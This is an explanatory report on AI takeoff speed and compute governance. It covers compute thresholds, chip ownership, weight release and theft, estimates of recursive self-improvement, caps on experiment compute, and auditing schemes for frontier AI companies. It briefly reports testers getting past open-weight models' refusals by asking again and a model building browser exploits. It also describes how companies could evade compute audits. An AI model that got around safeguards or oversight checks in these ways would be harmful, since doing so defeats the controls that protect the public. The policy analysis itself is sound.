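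The number of models above a fixed threshold will rise quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* gives a 90% confidence interval of 45 to 148 such models by the end of 2028.

Most of those models will be far from the frontier by then, so these totals overstate the number of developers in a race to B. A better guide is the number of models whose training uses more than a tenth of the compute of the largest run. Epoch AI expects 11 such models in 2030, with scenarios ranging from 3 to 56. Since one company often makes several models, those 11 might come from five or six developers.

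A high threshold creates the opposite problem for regulators, because some of the closest followers don't reach it. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train, just under the EU threshold. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP and scored slightly higher on the index than xAI's Grok 4, which was released six and a half months earlier. Epoch AI speculatively estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If those figures are right, Grok 4 used about 86 times as much compute as Kimi K2.5.

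A rule that applies only to training runs above 10^26 FLOP might therefore cover the leader and its nearest American rivals but miss the Chinese developers half a year behind. That omission would hardly matter in a one-month takeoff, but in an 18-month takeoff the threshold would have to fall well below 10^25 FLOP to include every developer that had reached A.

### Developers, owners and sites

An increase in the number of developers may not add places to inspect. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a regulator can also approach the companies that rent it to them. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google.

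Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute the five leading laboratories used at the end of 2025. The figures are medians, and the ranges for OpenAI and Google DeepMind overlap so much that either could have used the most.

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | Main owners of the hardware |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
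| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | SpaceX |

Seven owners supply most of these five laboratories' compute. If ten new developers rented from the same seven, the number of owners would not change. Ownership has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All five companies are American, so one government has legal authority over most of the world's AI compute.

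This weakens the claim that a slow takeoff makes enforcement much harder, at least for developers who rent from large American companies. Regulators could work through the seven owners to count customers, see how much each one rents and cut off a customer's access. But an owner may not know what a customer is computing, and Google, Meta and SpaceX would be supervising their own laboratories. The Chinese followers also mostly rely on chips in China, which American law reaches only through export rules.

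Companies outside the big five also own a lot of compute. Epoch AI estimates that roughly 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips had been sold by the end of 2025, with about 16 million in operation. The other companies' 29% share of the chips sold would be about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, or about 145 times the 40,000 needed to train a dangerous model in a year in the earlier worked example. The ownership estimates leave out smuggled chips.

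Companies that don't compete at the frontier also hold many chips. The five laboratories in the table used around 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the operating total. The rest powered things like advertising systems, search and cloud customers' projects. In a slow takeoff, some owners would have time to transfer those chips to new AI developers, but few could do so in a takeoff of a few weeks.

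### Whether rising costs will thin the field

If training runs keep getting more expensive, fewer companies will be able to pay for them, and even a slow takeoff might involve only a few developers. In the middle scenario of Epoch AI's 2025 projection, the largest training cluster costs $200 billion by 2030. In its low scenario, spending levels off at $30 billion, only one or two developers continue spending that much, and only three models a year are trained at close to the scale of the largest run.

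In the low scenario, AI disappoints investors over the next two years. In the high scenario, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion, more than 50 models a year come near the frontier, and investors think widespread automation is imminent. An approaching takeoff looks much more like the high scenario, so costs are most likely to reduce the number of developers near the frontier when the danger is furthest away.

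Following also takes much less compute and money than leading. At the 30% of peak speed assumed earlier, V4-Pro's training run would have needed about 3,700 H100-equivalents for 100 days, or 0.6% of what SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. A developer also has to pay for experiments, data and staff. Even so, Z.ai had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI, and in June 2026 its GLM-5.2 was four to seven months behind the leaders on AISI's tests. By July 2026 investors valued the company at $65 billion, so it can now afford much larger runs.

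If takeoff is slow because each improvement needs a bigger cluster than the last, high costs may still limit the number of developers. Followers with a few thousand chips would reach A and get stuck there, and only the largest owners of compute would continue towards B. Regulators worried mainly about B would have few actors to watch for years, but those worried about what people could do with A would still have to cover everyone.

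### Released and stolen weights

The counts so far assume that each developer keeps its model weights private. If one developer publishes the weights of a model that has reached A, everyone with enough chips to run it has reached A too, however far behind their own models are. If the Chinese rival six months behind the leader did this on the day it reached A, the table's figures for the two longer takeoffs would be far too low from then on.

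Running such a model may soon take very little hardware. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year. At that rate, people could run A-level models at home before the end of an 18-month takeoff.

AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of open-weight models. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, and the testers asked again. The open-weight models were also cheaper to use. One attempt at the simulated network attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could use public Firefox security fixes that hadn't yet reached users to build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each.

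The closed models' lead still has some value. AISI treats it as time for defenders who can use the best closed systems to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. Once a model is published, neither its developer nor a government can withdraw the copies. Barnett rates the release of a catastrophically dangerous model as almost impossible to reverse, and losing track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse. To contain a released model, governments would have to find and monitor even small clusters able to run it, which he thinks may be prohibitively hard.

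Theft works the same way, and it can happen even in the fastest takeoff. If a foreign government steals the leader's model ten days after it reaches A, that country's lag falls from six months to ten days. What it can do next depends on how many chips it has. With hundreds of thousands, it could run its own research programme and start its own takeoff. Limiting a rival's compute is therefore still useful after a theft, although it does nothing to prevent one.

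### Warning time

Takeoff speed also determines how much a government can do after the danger becomes obvious. Suppose a government adopts no compute rules until the leader reaches A, and then starts work on the same day. The previous section's lead times give a rough idea of what would be ready before the leader reached B:

| Takeoff | Measures ready in time |
|---|---|
| 1 month | Only orders under existing legal powers, such as the November rule on renting chips to foreign companies |
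| 6 months | Reports on large training runs and data centres |
| 18 months | Also a chip register and location software |
| 48 months | Also extra components on most new circuit boards, and perhaps verification equipment in data centres |

A change to the chip itself would come too late even in the 48-month case, since it would take about five years to reach most of the world's compute.

The actual warning time is shorter because someone must first notice that the leader has reached A. An investigation as long as METR's at Anthropic, which took eleven weeks with the company's cooperation, would outlast a one-month takeoff and use up nearly half of a six-month one. In the six-month case, a reporting rule that then took three months to set up would be ready only about two weeks before the takeoff ended. If the company also hid its progress for a month, the rule would come too late.

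Slower takeoffs also produce clearer warnings. Over several years, people would see AI systems replace research staff, attack companies or cause accidents, and legislators might accept measures that they would reject if the only evidence were a forecast. Regulators could also correct mistakes in their first rules. If a takeoff lasted only weeks, the public might not notice anything unusual until it was over.

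A fast takeoff can still follow a long period of warning, as in the earlier example of an arrival in 2045. Governments would then have to act on evidence about weaker systems, before the event that would persuade most people.

### Which takeoff suits compute rules better

The main argument for a slow takeoff is that it gives regulators time to finish the slower measures and improve the rules with practice. If progress towards B depends on ever larger clusters, regulators can also watch those clusters grow. But a slow takeoff gives outsiders time to gain ground too. Over a 48-month takeoff, groups like the one with sixteen H100s in the earlier example might start training their own A-level models before the leader reached B, and the fifteen developers in the example would be only the ones regulators knew about. Governments might also start their own projects.

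Supporters of the opposite view emphasise that a fast takeoff involves few actors. During a one-month takeoff, the regulator has to watch one company and the few data centres where it runs its research, and in the invented example a single government has authority over all of them. Competitors have no time to catch up, algorithms have no time to make small clusters dangerous, and chips have no time to spread, so a single order to stop would cover everyone who mattered at that moment. But a month is too short to write the law, install the monitoring and train the inspectors, so all of this would have to be done beforehand.

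Suppose a chip register takes a year to build and works only if every developer at A complies. Under the compliance figures, a register that exists before the leader reaches A has a 95% chance of working in a one-month takeoff, 81% at six months, 77% at 18 and 46% at 48. If the government starts building it only when the leader reaches A, the chance is zero in the two shorter takeoffs and unchanged in the longer two. A government that has built the register in advance therefore does best in a fast takeoff, while an unprepared one does best in a takeoff just long enough to finish it.

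The disadvantage of a slow takeoff depends on how likely each developer is to comply with the rules. If years of practice raised that likelihood from 95% to 99%, the chance that all fifteen developers complied would rise from 46% to 86%. That is higher than the 81% chance for four developers at 95% each in a six-month takeoff. If one of the fifteen released its model weights, this advantage would disappear, because the rules don't bind the thousands of people who could download them.

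## Whether AI could speed up its own progress without more chips

A takeoff of a few months leaves no time to build new chip factories, so most of the progress would have to come from better software running on existing chips. Economists have begun to estimate whether AI systems could produce that software fast enough for progress to keep accelerating. Most of their estimates are close to the threshold for this, some above and some below.

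### The loop and its condition

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, describe a company whose AI can do every task in AI research, from choosing the questions to training the next model. Suppose the company then buys no more chips and hires nobody. Progress could still feed on itself:

1. The company runs as many copies of the AI as its chips allow and puts them to work on research.
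2. The copies find better software, meaning model designs, training methods, data and the tools around a model.
3. Some improvements let each copy run on less compute, so the same chips can run more copies. Others let the company train a more capable model with the same training compute.
4. This larger and more capable research staff finds the next improvements.

Step 1 alone could be a big jump. Eth and Davidson expect that the company could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

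Diminishing returns work against the feedback loop, because researchers find the easy improvements first and can make each one only once. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the example of removing duplicated text from training data.

Whether AI could speed up its own progress without more chips depends on the returns to software research, usually written r. This is the number of times software quality doubles when cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles once. Software quality here means how much research a fixed stock of chips can do. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the last. If r is above one, software quality more than doubles each time, so the next doubling takes less time and progress accelerates. If r is below one, each doubling takes longer than the last.

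Suppose the first doubling of cumulative effort takes 12 months. If r is 1.2, software quality rises by a factor of 2^1.2, or 2.3. The next doubling needs twice the work, but the staff is 2.3 times as productive, so it takes 10.4 months. If r is 0.8, quality rises by a factor of only 1.74, and the next doubling takes 13.8 months.

| | r = 1.2 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| First doubling of research effort | 12 months | 12 months |
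| Second | 10.4 months | 13.8 months |
| Third | 9.1 months | 15.8 months |
| Tenth | 3.4 months | 42 months |
| All ten together | 5.8 years | 20 years |
| Gain in software quality after ten | 4,096-fold | 256-fold |

At 1.2, the doublings speed up so quickly that, in theory, infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Real software must have some limit, and Davidson and Houlden's model in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes the distance to that limit as an input.

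The starting speed matters as much as r. If a huge AI workforce completed the first doubling in one month, every time in the table would shrink to a twelfth. The company with r at 0.8 would then improve its software 256-fold in 20 months. This wouldn't count as a software intelligence explosion, because progress would be slowing throughout, but a regulator might not notice the difference until late.

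### Estimates of the returns

Researchers estimate r by comparing growth in software efficiency with growth in the research workforce over the same period. If software efficiency doubled three times while the workforce doubled twice, r was about 1.5. This works because cumulative research effort grows as fast as yearly effort when both grow at a steady exponential rate.

Eth and Davidson collected efficiency trends from several fields, and for language models they settled on a doubling every six months. This was a compromise between Ho and colleagues' estimate of eight months for training and just under four months for running costs, which also fell because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Tadepalli estimates that staff at leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022, or 1.24 doublings a year. Dividing the two yearly doublings of efficiency by 1.24 would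 give an r of about 1.6.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, published by Epoch AI, Tadepalli compares his own figure with earlier ones, including those from a study of computer chess by Erdil and colleagues and from Ho and Whitfill (2025).

| Source | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
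| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mostly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Four of the five central estimates are above one, but four of the five ranges extend below one. The estimates are based on the assumptions that AI can replace human researchers and that compute for experiments doesn't limit progress.

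### Two conditions instead of one

The usual calculation treats all research labour as interchangeable. Tadepalli objects that this implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. He finds that implausible, and for the same reason doubts that many copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one.

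His model divides AI research into many tasks, all of them necessary. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do. Efficiency is how much work a unit of compute does on the tasks that AI can do. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and faster progress in one can't make up for slow progress in the other.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people hold everything up. The most research a company can do with unlimited compute is

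research ceiling = human-only research × (1 − automated share)^(−1/(1 − σ))

where σ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. At Tadepalli's σ of 0.61, a company whose AI can do half of the tasks could do at most about six times as much research as its people could alone. At 90% of tasks, the ceiling is about 370 times.

If only AI's capability improves, the same number of AI workers is spread over more tasks. Suppose a company has 500 human researchers and enough chips to run AI that does the work of 1,000 more. It can't do more research than 1,500 people could, even if AI learns to do nearly every task.

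Each condition requires its own returns figure to be above one. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth in the work AI can do per unit of compute (0.92 in natural logarithms, or about 2.5-fold) by the growth in research staff (0.86). The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli uses METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, which doubled every 131 days from 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. Using the time people spent on 96 of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of task length automates about 60% of the research hours that still need a human. This gives capability returns of 3.45, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22.

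Tadepalli then drew the model's six inputs at random 200,000 times, from ranges covering the published evidence. Both conditions held in 49% of draws. Only efficiency fell short in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in 7%. He warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the data are noisy and describe past AI development. The finding that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of draws is more robust.

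The rate of efficiency progress is also the largest source of uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing it exactly would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing the other five inputs together would remove 24%. No explosion occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but one occurred in 85% of the fastest fifth.

Tadepalli's own rate is an average of four estimates, weighted by judgement. The lowest comes from the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues and counts only gains that don't depend on a model's scale, about 2.6-fold over eleven years. Dropping it and keeping the relative weights of the other three would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26.

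The model includes only the compute that runs AI researchers. It leaves out limits from training compute and experiment compute, and Tadepalli describes experiment compute as one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. It also leaves out AI with better research judgement than any human and the case in which AI does all of the research, either of which could make an explosion more likely.

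### The compute-bottleneck objection

The main objection to the loop is that AI research is experimental. Nobody can be sure a new training method works without trying it, which takes compute. If the stock of chips is fixed, a million extra AI researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Economists express this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. If the elasticity between compute and research labour is above one, more labour can make up for missing compute. If it is below one, progress has a maximum speed however many researchers join. A standard formula, giving equal weight to both inputs, is

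pace of progress = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

where ρ = (elasticity − 1) / elasticity. With compute fixed at 1 and ρ below zero, the labour term shrinks to nothing as labour grows, and the pace approaches 2^(−1/ρ).

| Elasticity | ρ | Maximum speed, as a multiple of today's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4 |
| 0.71 | −0.4 | 6 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024 |
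| 1 or more | 0 or more | No maximum |

Epoch AI made this argument in a post that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes and answers. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it pointed to a figure of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that at that level a software explosion would stop before efficiency improved tenfold.

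Davidson, who co-wrote the report with Eth, begins his Forethought reply by arguing that estimates borrowed from manufacturing are weak evidence about AI research. Manufacturing studies observe small changes, often only a twofold change in the ratio of workers to machines, while an intelligence explosion would change the ratio of researchers to compute by many powers of ten. The studies also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, economists find higher elasticities of substitution, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks that fast AI workers could reorganise research in days or weeks.

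Another reply is that compute matters to researchers only as a means to run experiments. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability, so the supposedly fixed input grows during the explosion. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are close in size to the largest training runs, which don't need less compute as the frontier advances. Davidson replies that the largest runs grew much faster than the total supply of chips over the past ten years, so the number of such experiments the world could run fell sharply, yet algorithmic progress didn't slow.

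That history is good evidence that near-frontier experiments don't limit progress, but total experiment compute still could, because it grew throughout those ten years and would stop growing in a software-only explosion.

By his own rough ranking, Davidson's most important reply to the objection that compute limits progress is that a company needs only one way to improve AI without compute-heavy experiments. It might extrapolate from small experiments, design much better experiments, or improve the tools around a model.

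He concludes that ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. In that range, bottlenecks would matter little until AI research labour had grown by several powers of ten. He puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%, where an explosion means a gain equivalent to 100,000 times more training compute in under a year without new hardware.

### Measuring the bottleneck at AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) replaces the manufacturing figure with an estimate based on 27 company-years of data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to salaries over that period. If companies responded by using far more compute for each employee, that would suggest that compute and labour can replace each other.

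Two versions of the calculation gave opposite answers. When the input was raw compute, the elasticity was 2.58, which means labour can easily replace compute. When the input was the number of experiments as large as a frontier training run, the elasticity was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

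The results differ because a single operation became cheaper while a frontier-sized experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. If the price of compute is measured per operation, it fell, and the growing share suggests that companies were replacing people with compute. If it is measured per frontier-sized experiment, it rose, and the growing share suggests that companies had to pay more because they couldn't do without compute.

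Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. That assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The headcounts also include staff who do no research. Changing how they calculated compute prices lowered the 2.58 estimate to 0.89. With that value, the formula above would cap progress at around 300 times today's pace.

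Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below one, an explosion can occur only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then have started an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find implausible. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) goes further and treats experiment compute as the only input to research, which rules out a software-only explosion by assumption.

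In the intermediate case, the elasticity is exactly one, so progress has no maximum speed but compute still matters. If compute provides two-thirds of research effort, AI labour raises only the remaining third, and r falls to a third of its value. According to a forum summary of the post by Ho and Whitfill, this puts their estimates of r below one. Their estimate of 1.89 for language models would fall to about 0.63.

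That reduction assumes that the number of useful experiments stays fixed. If better algorithms multiply experiments as fast as they multiply AI researchers, as Davidson argues, both inputs grow together and the full 1.89 applies. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether small experiments can predict what will work in a large model.

There is some reason to doubt that AI could speed up its own progress without more chips, since Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, consider an extreme case in which better algorithms help only as long as a company has enough training compute to use them. With chips held fixed, capabilities would then rise for a while and stop. But they also suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because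 companies kept buying more chips. AI researchers working with a fixed number of chips might look for methods that make the best use of them.

### What AI already does in AI research

During 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI published several measurements of their models' role in research. Cunningham and colleagues collected the figures below, except for the last row, which comes from Anthropic's September post on measuring the pace of AI development. For that study, Anthropic staff divided the company's model research into 378 kinds of task.

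| Reported figure | Caveat |
|---|---|
| Anthropic staff estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive (April) | Self-reported, and very likely too high according to Cunningham and colleagues |
| Anthropic engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter as in 2024 | Lines of code are a poor measure of research progress |
| Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers at research decisions 64% of the time (April), against 50% for Claude models released in 2025 | Anthropic assessed its own model |
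| The share of OpenAI's research compute spent on running coding models internally grew 100-fold in six months (July) | The share must have started at 1% or less, and it measures spending, not results |
| Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development (August), up from under 1% in February | Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and published only totals |

All of these figures rose quickly, and all come from companies with a commercial interest in impressive numbers. An outside survey by METR found smaller gains, with technical workers estimating that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive. In tests reported by Anthropic and OpenAI, models beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to work on optimisation problems, but they rarely solved complex debugging problems.

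METR also compared what people and AI agents achieve for the same money in a public contest to train NanoGPT, a small language model, as quickly as possible. Human work costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Cunningham and colleagues take this as a sign that agents soon run out of easy improvements and that spending more on agents currently adds little. The comparison covers only one task, and the data on the agents' progress come from a single run.

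AI's uneven abilities can also produce a temporary burst of progress. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI reduced the compute needed for that process to zero, the total would only halve. Progress would then return to the rate at which people improved the other process.

### Whether the loop is strong enough now

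Cunningham and colleagues combine the evidence into one condition. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

return to research × research gained per unit of capability × capability gained per unit of algorithmic efficiency > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index and set the last term at 6.5, since a model gains about 6.5 index points when its training compute rises 2.7-fold. They assume better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. The middle term must then be above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one extra index point has to raise research productivity by at least 15%.

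The recent figure appears to be lower. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when evidence that AI helped engineers was inconclusive. If productivity has risen fourfold since then, as Anthropic's staff estimated, the average gain is 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the loops aren't yet strong enough to sustain acceleration on their own, although they appear to be getting stronger.

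This conclusion depends heavily on the assumed threefold rate of algorithmic progress. The sixfold rate that Ho and colleagues derived from the same kind of capability index would raise the return to research to 1.6 and lower the threshold to about 9%, the same as the estimated gain. At Epoch AI's guess of tenfold, the threshold would be 7%, and the condition would already hold. Both figures assume that research inputs grow threefold a year. If they have grown faster, as OpenAI's spending on internal coding models suggests, the threshold would be higher.

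METR's assessment of Anthropic, published after the paper, gives mixed evidence. Spread over 16 index points, the staff's estimate of a twelvefold productivity gain would be 17% a point, which is above the original threshold, but the twofold speed-up in measured progress would be only 4% a point. The company's best internal model probably scores higher than Opus 4.8, which would reduce both percentages. Measured progress is closer to what the condition requires because it includes time lost waiting for experiments. However, an average over nearly two years understates the latest gains if each new model helps more than the last.

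Better data would do more to settle this question than better economic models. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the training compute of their recent AI models and to say how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research. No public figures exist for spending on those systems. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen compute budgets, which would directly test whether compute is a bottleneck. A cheaper option, also from Cunningham and colleagues, is to ask research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

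## What compute rules can do when progress comes from software

If the feedback loop turns out to be strong enough and starts in a company that already has a million H100-equivalents, progress can keep accelerating without the company buying more chips.

Whether a compute rule affects this company depends mostly on whether the rule limits the supply of chips or their use. Supply rules take years to work because they change only how many chips are added to the existing stock. Use rules limit what an owner does with chips it already has, so they can take effect within days if officials have the legal power to impose them and some way to check compliance.

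### Limits on new chips

Suppose a government stopped all chip deliveries on the day the takeoff began, and the company's chip stock would otherwise have doubled every seven months, like the world's. The company would have 67% of the chips it would otherwise have had after four months, and 17% after 18 months. A complete ban would therefore hardly affect a four-month takeoff but would matter a lot in a slower one.

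A ban on new sales alone would be weaker still, because companies with existing contracts would keep receiving chips unless the government also blocked those deliveries. Anthropic, for example, has reported that it obtains most of its compute under multi-year commitments made well before it uses the hardware (Gan 2026, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*).

Limits on chip sales affect followers more than the leader, since a rival that copies the leader's methods still needs chips to run AI systems that do research. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in August 2026 that the United States close gaps in its chip export controls and tighten its controls on chipmaking equipment. It thinks a longer American lead would give more time to manage the risks of automated research.

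### Training thresholds and registers

A licence requirement for large training runs still restrains an AI company at first, because the model that can replace its research staff will probably come from a very large run. After that, the company can improve its tools, its training methods and the efficiency of each AI researcher without another run above the threshold.

The threshold also lets through more capable models as training methods improve. Suppose it is 10^26 FLOP and training efficiency doubles five times during the takeoff. A run just below the threshold would then produce a model as good as one that took 3.2 × 10^27 FLOP with the old methods. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a white paper on how governments could pause AI development, recommends letting regulators revise thresholds quickly. In this example, they would have to lower the threshold 32-fold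 within months to keep covering the same models. A licence could do more if it had continuing conditions, such as requiring permission before the model is used for AI research.

A register of compute clusters can't stop anything by itself, but it would be well suited to a software-driven takeoff. The number of chips in each cluster would barely change in a few months, so a register that officials completed beforehand would stay accurate. They could use it to decide where to send inspectors and to estimate how many chips the company could switch to research if it stopped serving customers.

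### Caps on experiment compute

A government could also limit the compute that developers use to test ideas. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, tried to estimate how much such a cap would slow algorithmic progress. He catalogued 36 pre-training innovations used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3, including those the models inherited from their predecessors. He chose these models because they were among the best open models of their time and their developers had described the training in detail.

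For each innovation, he estimated the total compute used to train all the models in the paper that introduced it. The transformer's total, for example, includes the ablation studies, in which researchers remove parts of a design to see what each contributes. He also recorded the combined peak speed of the hardware, where the paper gave enough information. The table shows some of his estimates, with hardware converted to H100-equivalents.

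| Innovation | Year | Operations (FLOP) | Hardware (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 | 0.08 |
| ZeRO, which spreads a model's memory across many chips | 2019 | Negligible | 50 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to compute the transformer's central step | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 | 2.5 |
| Rule for balancing a model's size against its training data | 2022 | 10^23 | No estimate |
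| FP8-LM, training with 8-bit numbers | 2023 | 10^23 | 16 |
| Multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several words at once | 2024 | 4 × 10^23 | No estimate |

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations to develop. Most of them perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so their inventors didn't have to train a whole model to show that the results were as good. Some still needed many chips at once because they were methods for splitting work across hundreds of processors.

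Barnett considered two kinds of cap. A FLOP cap would give each developer a budget of operations, perhaps 10^21 a month, which cloud providers or counters inside the chips could enforce. A hardware cap would limit the total speed of the AI chips that a developer may own or use. He found that either limiting operations to the compute that trained GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or limiting hardware to eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations. He concluded that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and that American export controls are unlikely to slow it in rival states, which probably have enough hardware already.

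The hardware cap may be even weaker than this result suggests, because researchers could run their chips for longer. Eight H100s working at 40% of peak speed for a year perform about 10^23 FLOP, and 29 of the 36 innovations used less compute than that. Some of the 29 would still be out of reach because they need many chips at once.

#### Why the caps would bite harder later

Among innovations that took a significant number of operations, the number of operations per innovation rose 2.53-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Hardware speed rose 2.14-fold a year (1.44 to 2.76). Barnett estimates that performance per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year, so cheaper chips don't fully explain the increase in compute.

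A fixed compute cap excludes more innovations each year because developing them takes increasing amounts of compute. By Barnett's figures, a limit of 10^22 FLOP would have allowed 23 of the 28 innovations from before 2024, but only one of the eight from 2024. If the trends continue to 2028, the median innovation will use about 1,000 H100s, and the median among those that need significant operations will use about 10^24 FLOP. Barnett thinks caps at those levels might slow progress, although they would still be 10 to 100 times lower than what developers used to train frontier models in 2025.

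Over time, algorithmic progress makes a fixed training threshold easier to evade, while a fixed cap on experiments gets tighter if new ideas need ever larger tests. But researchers may be running larger experiments just because they have more chips. Either explanation would fit the data, in which operations and available hardware rise together. The jump in 2024 may also partly reflect the choice of models, since five of that year's eight innovations came from DeepSeek itself.

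#### What the 36 innovations leave out

The figures cover only published successes. They omit failed experiments, early exploration and most later tests at larger scale, all of which would make real research harder under a cap. They also omit any discoveries that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic kept secret. But Barnett expects that researchers with less compute would run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones earlier and look for ideas that take less compute to test. His figures are therefore a lower bound on the compute that researchers used, but not on what they needed.

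The study also covers only pre-training. Innovations in later training steps may have been cheaper to develop, though that may change as companies spend more on those steps.

Another weakness is that the count gives every innovation equal weight. In Gundlach and colleagues' analysis, the transformer and the rule for balancing model size against data account for 88% of the explained efficiency gains. A cap at GPT-2's compute would have allowed the transformer, the more valuable of the two, and blocked the balancing rule. A government can't know in advance whether its cap will block the next idea of that importance.

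### Checks on what the chips are doing

Equipment that can distinguish training from inference would miss much of a software-driven takeoff, even if governments had it in time. An AI system doing research by reading papers and writing code is running inference, and on the chip its workload may look the same as that of a coding assistant working for a customer. To tell them apart, regulators would need to know who is using the model and for what purpose.

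In *The Closing Window*, Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference once a dangerous model exists. Monitors could look for forbidden work, such as AI research, or they could verify that chips run only models on an approved list. The approved list is simpler to apply, but if a model that can automate research is left off it, ordinary customers can't use that model either.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) is the most detailed proposal for checking, without new hardware, how companies use their compute. The group wrote it after more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. It would send auditors into the companies, with the same access as trusted staff, to check that compute reported as serving outside customers was really used for that.

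A company could try to get around this by paying an outside firm to generate training data with the firm's own model, so the AI Futures Project would have companies agree not to buy AI-generated data. They would also agree not to train on records of their customers' use. The group thinks that interviews with whistleblowers, legal protection for them and harsh penalties might be enough to enforce the rules. It therefore believes the US government could require companies to slow down almost immediately, although preparation would make the slowdown cheaper and more effective. Nobody has tested these proposals, which the group says took about a week's work.

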